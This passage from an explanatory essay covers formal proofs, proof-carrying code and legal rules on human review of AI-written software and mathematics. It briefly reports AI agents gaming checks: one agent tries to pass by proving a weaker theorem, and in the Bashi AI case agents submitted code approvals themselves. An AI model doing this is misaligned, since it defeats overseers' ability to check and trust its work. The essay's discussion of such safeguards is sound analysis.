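The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic restated the expected outcomes of these tests as properties of the compiled programs. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked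 them.

For each of the 239 entry points, the theorem states that on any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading memory it shouldn't) or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever test a tiny fraction of them.

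The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Reading even 180 million lines at ten seconds each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the kernel has checked them.

The theorems have several limits:

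- They cover only what the 239 entry points run. A library may have many functions that no fuzz test calls.
- They assume a single thread, meaning that the program does one thing at a time. Bugs that occur when two threads change the same data are outside their scope.
- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, running on a model of the Linux operating system with a fixed amount of memory. Most phones and laptops use other processors, and therefore run different compiled versions of the same library.

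The property is also limited. A compression library could return the wrong file every time without crashing, and the theorem would still hold unless the fuzz test contained an assertion comparing the files. The empty-list program would also pass, since it never crashes. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

The project probably moved so fast because the property was modest. "It doesn't crash" means much the same for every program, and people had already written the fuzz tests, so nobody had to work out what each of the 123 libraries was for. The property is also valuable. Heartbleed was a memory-safety error that made OpenSSL send strangers the contents of memory it should not have read.

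Claude also fixed bugs in some of the libraries. A fix doesn't protect anyone until the library's maintainers merge it and users install the new version. Anthropic has published proofs for entry points that needed no changes to the code, and specifications for the ones Claude could not prove. It has invited others to check the work.

### Code that comes with its own proof

So far, a person has always been free to ignore a proof. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula described a system in which a proof takes effect without a human reader. He wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's code safely, without trusting the stranger. The system works like this:

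1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The stranger writes a program and uses a tool to derive a formula from it. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The stranger proves the formula and sends the program together with the proof.
4. The receiving computer derives the formula again from the program it has received, and checks that the proof establishes this formula.
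5. If the check succeeds, the computer runs the program. Otherwise, it rejects the program.

Suppose the policy lets programs read a table with 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15. The stranger's program takes a natural number i and reads entry i if i is less than 16. The formula is "for every natural number i, if i < 16, then i ≤ 15", which is easy to prove.

Suppose an attacker intercepts the program and changes the 16 to 17, so that the program can read whatever is stored just after the table. The receiving computer derives the formula "if i < 17, then i ≤ 15". This is false when i is 16, so no valid proof of it exists. The attacker can't reuse the old proof either, because it proves a different formula.

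Finding a proof may take a long time, but the stranger does that work, and the receiving computer only has to check the result. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the program, so the method is attractive for AI-written code. De Moura would add the condition that the company selling the AI should not also control the checker, because that would be a conflict of interest.

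Lean users have built a related gate for AI-written proofs. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a project template in which one folder holds only the theorem statements. Two programs check the AI's proofs against those statements, so an agent can't pass by proving something weaker. The check can run automatically on GitHub and controls what gets into a repository. If a team proved properties of its software this way and deployed after every merge, the same check would also control what customers use.

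Premise 2, that a proof has effects only through uptake, still holds here, because the receiving computer relies on the proof when it runs the program. Step 3 is harder to defend, because the proof can take effect without a new human decision. The owner's safety policy is a standing decision that lets a proof take effect as fast as code. But a theorem about prime numbers would have no effect if sent to the same computer, because the policy doesn't mention prime numbers.

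For the shop, the hardest part of such a system would be writing the specification. A program that never charges anyone satisfies the rule "Never charge a customer more than once for an order." The shop could add that the program must charge the customer once whenever the bank approves the payment. But if the bank's reply is lost, the program can't tell whether the bank has already taken the money. The specification would therefore need to include an assumption that the bank ignores a repeated request with the same idempotency key. This is the kind of premise Fetzer had in mind, and the shop's engineers could establish it only by testing the bank's system.

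If agents then deployed every change that came with a proof, a mistake in the specification could affect every change, and no reviewer would be looking at the code. But the engineers could spend a week on one page of specification, which they could never do for each change. They would also have to keep reviewing the specification as the business changed. If the shop began to let customers pay in installments, a program that charged only once per order would still be correct under the old specification, but the shop would collect only the first installment.

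The engineers would also have to decide what the program can access. A proof about charges doesn't prevent the retry code from copying customers' addresses to another server. Someone could add a rule against this to the specification, but would have to think of it first. It is safer not to give the program access to the addresses. The bank could also cap how much the program can charge in an hour, which would limit the damage even if the specification had an unnoticed error.

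## Where laws and institutions place the human check

A bank that caps how much a shop's software can charge in an hour imposes a rule on code that nobody at the bank has read. Governments, journals and professional groups also make rules for machine-written output. These rules can apply when someone generates an output, accepts it into a shared collection, deploys it, or discloses it to others.

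### What a rule can catch at each point

A rule about generation applies before the output exists. In their joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A codebreaking method is dangerous as soon as an attacker has it, so a later rule may come too late. But a rule about generation also blocks good uses. The designers of HAWK, for example, needed somebody to find the attack on it. Such a rule also restrains only those who follow it, and the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The rule is little help with everyday code, because nobody can tell from a request for code that retries payments whether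 the result will bill people twice.

Acceptance is the first point where a person can examine the actual text. A reader may notice a missing idempotency key, a poor definition or a theorem that is weaker than its name suggests. Many software projects have written rules for this point. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

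Reviewing AI-generated contributions takes time, and it may also become harder for newcomers to get their changes accepted. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, projects facing more AI-generated contributions merged about 18% fewer of the changes offered by one-time contributors than otherwise expected. Rules about acceptance fail when reviewers approve changes without reading them, and these rules don't cover commands that an agent runs directly.

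A rule about deployment can catch a fault whatever its origin, such as the one in the nine-year-old code that cost Knight Capital $460 million. It may limit what a program can access, require a staged release, or stop the program when something looks wrong. Limits sometimes block legitimate business, and they don't stop damage that stays below them. Suppose the shop normally charges its customers $4,000 an hour, and the bank caps charges at $10,000 an hour to allow for busy days. If the retry code billed every customer twice, the total would be $8,000, and the cap would not stop it.

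Disclosure lets outsiders look for problems and protect themselves. It can also help attackers, and it achieves little if recipients can't judge the information. Stanford Law School notes, for example, that no standard audit covers software that AI agents both write and test.

### What binding rules for software require

Four rules in Europe and the United States use these points in different ways. None of them requires a person to read code.

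| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | What people must examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | The system's behavior in use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 | The product's security, by a method the manufacturer chooses |
| US change plans for medical devices | Optional, available since December 2022 | The plan in advance, and test results for the changes |
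| US market access rule | In force since 2011 | The limits on trading, at least once a year |

Article 14 of the AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them while they run. The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, stop the system, and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

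The EU has postponed these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation delayed the date for eight categories of use by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, but left the oversight duties unchanged. High-risk AI inside products that have their own safety laws has until August 2028, when the act will take full effect, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give the EU more time.

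Even when Article 14 applies, it will not require anyone to review the shop's retry code. An agent that writes payment software is not in any of the eight categories, and the retry code itself is ordinary software, even though an AI wrote it.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because it covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whoever or whatever wrote the code. A manufacturer must assess the security risks, avoid selling a product with known exploitable weaknesses, test and review the product's security regularly, and fix weaknesses for a support period that is normally at least five years. The act lets the manufacturer choose whether a person or a program does the reviewing. Most manufacturers can assess their own compliance, though makers of some products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor. These duties apply from December 11, 2027.

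Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product, and to send fuller details within 72 hours. This rule governs disclosure, and it can limit the damage even if every earlier check failed.

The act also requires products, where practical, to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out, so the user makes one standing decision instead of approving each update. Automatic installation gets repairs to people who would never install them by hand, but a faulty update can spread the same way, as CrowdStrike's did. The shop's payment code probably falls outside the act because it runs on the shop's own servers, unless it supports a product such as a phone app that the shop distributes.

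US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. Normally the FDA must review any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In its guidance for devices that contain AI, completed in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the tests each change must pass, and an assessment of the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without seeking approval again.

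FDA staff therefore review the plan, and the manufacturer has to show that each change meets it. The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically. This resembles the shop's rule for merging whatever passes its tests, except that a regulator examines the tests before the decision takes effect, and the decision covers only the changes listed in the plan. US quality rules also require manufacturers to review, test and approve design changes, though they don't require anyone to read every line of code.

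The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires a broker with direct access to a stock exchange to have controls that reject orders above preset financial limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually. Nobody has to examine the trading software itself. Nobody has to approve each order either, because that would be impossible at the speed of modern trading.

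Knight broke this rule and paid a $12 million penalty on top of its losses. The rule was already in force on the day of the failure, but a legal duty to set limits only helps if the firm builds them. If Knight had complied, the limits could have stopped the orders even though nobody at the firm understood what the old code was doing.

### What mathematicians ask of one another

Mathematics has no equivalent of these laws. Journals require peer review before they accept a paper, but authors can post it online without any referee's approval, and others can start using it the same day.

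Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling those who can repair a weakness before telling everyone else. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software bugs, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one. That is long enough to repair a program but much too short to replace an encryption method across the internet. The two companies behind the December 2026 findings consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and they are withholding both the methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. These companies and a few officials therefore decide what the public can know, and outsiders have no way to appeal.

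Mathematicians had begun asking for new norms earlier in the year. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 urged them to set their own standards for AI independently of government, The Next Web reports. It also asked governments for much more public oversight of the AI industry and for public computing facilities as an alternative to AI companies' systems.

On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published their statement, which Tao posted on his blog. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. A long process of talks and simplification followed, ideally ending in a textbook students could read. They fear that the "mass production" of true-or-false answers will cut this process short, and they object to rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work.

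The signatories don't oppose all use of AI. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. They propose no specific rule and leave the outcome largely to "the humans in control of this technology". Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted in *Proofs and Prompts* that their objections "will not age well". Hairer (2026) reports in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by September 22.

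The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine academics. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board and they decided to create an independent group instead. In *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the members say they take no payment and have no decision-making power at any company. They include Hairer, who signed the medallists' statement, and Gowers, who declined to sign it.

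In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI announced that its new model had settled more than 100 long-standing problems. It also said that the advisory group would not advise it on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics", as quoted by NPR. The group could therefore advise on disclosure, but OpenAI kept decisions about generating mathematics to itself.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside researchers can't use. The rest of the paper, which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, deals with results that companies still produce. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the usual norms apply, which means posting the paper, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. If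 nobody understands the result yet, the company should at least have a model search for earlier work to cite and write the proof up readably. It should also formalize the proof where possible and help pay for the effort to understand it, though existing nonprofit institutions should decide how to spend the money.

OpenAI followed some of this advice when it released its results a week later, as described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, as the group wanted, and estimated that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. It also promised to fund workshops. But it used its own GitHub repository while it looked into alternatives, although the group had asked for one that no AI company controls. The group had also asked for a summary of the model's reasoning for every result,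 and OpenAI published ten summaries for 372 problems. OpenAI disagreed with the request to stop testing, saying it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics.

Hairer had written that AI companies could ignore the group, and that it would be naive to think they wouldn't try to use its statements for publicity. He joined because if he refused to answer when a company asked how to do better, it would be hard to complain about the company's behavior afterwards. Jerome Buzzi replied under Hairer's post that the companies could have hired mathematicians long ago if they had cared about academic standards.

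Universities have more power over acceptance than advisers do, because they decide whom to hire and promote. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities reward a wider range of work, that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that subject experts guide the libraries. If a department gave credit for explaining someone else's theorem, more people might take on work like Lei and Ren's. The participants concede that the changes may temporarily increase faculty workload.

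Voluntary norms are less worrying for most mathematics than they would be for payment software. If OpenAI publishes a badly explained theorem, mathematicians lose time and perhaps credit, but they can decline to use it. If a result can be used to break encryption, though, people who rely on that encryption can't protect themselves by declining to use the result.

### Reading every change or the dangerous ones

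A legislature could go further and require human review of all AI-written code before deployment. The main argument is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are harmless. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app for its insulin pump because the app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. The FDA counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths. Because the fault was in the app and not the pump itself, a quick sort by risk might have classed the change as minor. Universal review would also keep engineers in the habit of reading code, which they will need to do when something breaks.

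The main argument against requiring human review of every change is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose a company's engineers can manage 400 minutes of careful reading a day, and AI agents produce 50 changes a day. If the engineers must review everything, each change gets eight minutes. If they instead spend 40 minutes on each of the five changes that touch payments or personal data, they have 200 minutes left. They can then spend about 22 minutes on each of nine changes chosen at random from the other 45.

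A legal duty to review everything could make matters worse. Overloaded reviewers would be tempted to approve code without reading it, and the records would not show whether they had. A regulator who checked Bashi AI's records, for example, would have found full compliance, even though agents had submitted some of the approvals.

To match review to risk, a team should consider what the code will be able to do when it runs, as well as what the change appears to be about. If one program holds an online shop's payment credentials and controls both its button colors and its card charges, a change to the buttons also runs with permission to charge cards. Splitting the program in two would make it much safer to exempt button colors from review. The team should also consider how much harm a mistake could do, how many people it could reach before someone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it.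 Random checks give the team some chance of finding changes it assigned to the wrong level of review.

On balance, the case for matching review to risk is stronger, provided teams enforce the limits on permissions and carry out the random checks. Without those safeguards, teams could easily start labeling whatever they don't have time to read as "low-risk".

Neither policy fully solves the separate problem of responsibility. When one agent writes the code, another tests it and a program deploys it, an injured customer may be unable to find anyone who made the mistake. Stanford Law School notes that vendors still sell such software under the same "as is" terms they used when engineers wrote and reviewed every line. Insurers have no category for it. Requiring a signature would provide a name, but that person might be an employee who had eight minutes to review the code and no real chance of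 finding the fault.

The law can assign responsibility without tracing the mistake to a person. From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective program can then claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, so the claim won't depend on whether a person read the code. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the shop's double-billed customers would have to rely on other laws. The market access rule instead makes one chief executive answer for the controls.

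### A web page and an insulin pump

Suppose an AI agent changes a sentence on the shop's website from "Delivery takes five days" to "Delivery takes three days". A rule about generation would be wasted effort, since the agent's request and output are both ordinary. At acceptance, a colleague who knows the delivery schedule can judge the sentence in seconds. If nobody checks and the sentence is wrong, some customers will be annoyed, but the shop can restore the old text in a minute and refund anyone who paid extra. The most useful rule about deployment is a technical limit that lets the agent edit text but not the code around it.

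Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2, 2026, requires publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule could apply to web pages, but the shop would probably not need to label a delivery time, since that is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest.

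The shop could reasonably publish such changes without human review and check a few of them later, but this depends on what people use the text for. If an insulin pump manufacturer's help page gave the dose to enter as 5 units instead of 0.5, a patient could enter it before anyone corrected the page. The web server would run as intended, and the harm would come from the patient acting on the text. Someone with medical knowledge should read that page before it goes online.

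Now suppose the agent changes the pump's dosing software. A simple version of the calculation takes the patient's blood glucose, subtracts the target, divides by the amount that one unit of insulin lowers it, and then subtracts any insulin still working from an earlier dose. For a patient at 260 mg/dL with a target of 110, whose glucose falls by 50 per unit and who has 2 units still working, the dose is

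(260 − 110) ÷ 50 − 2 = 1 unit

If the new version leaves out the last subtraction, the pump delivers 3 units. The patient then has 5 units of insulin working, which by the same arithmetic would lower glucose by 250, from 260 to 10. Any level below 54 is dangerous, and one near 10 could be fatal.

Banning AI from writing dosing software would prevent this particular mistake, but people can leave out a subtraction too. The manufacturer would do better to control the inputs, for instance by having specialists write the dosing specification before the agent starts. Before the manufacturer accepts the change, someone who understands both insulin and the code should read it and have the power to reject it. That person should also check less obvious cases, such as what the pump does when the glucose sensor stops sending readings. A formal proof could show that the program always subtracts the insulin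 still working, but not that the pump's estimate of how long insulin works is right for a given patient.

Deployment needs its own checks. A limit of 10 units per dose would not stop a wrong dose of 3 units, just as the bank's cap would not stop the double billing. A separate safety program could catch the mistake by predicting the patient's glucose and refusing any dose likely to push it too low, as long as it doesn't share the faulty calculation. A staged release would limit how many patients got the new version first, but even that group would need close monitoring because insulin can't be removed once it is injected.

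In the United States, the manufacturer could release the change under its existing authorization only if an agreed plan listed it and the new version passed the plan's tests. Otherwise, a change this important to safety would need a new FDA review. The manufacturer must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, normally within 30 days. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act leaves medical devices to their own safety law. Disclosure can protect patients who haven't yet installed the new version, but a report after 30 days comes far too late for those already using it. Most of the protection therefore has to come before the pump delivers its first dose under the new version.
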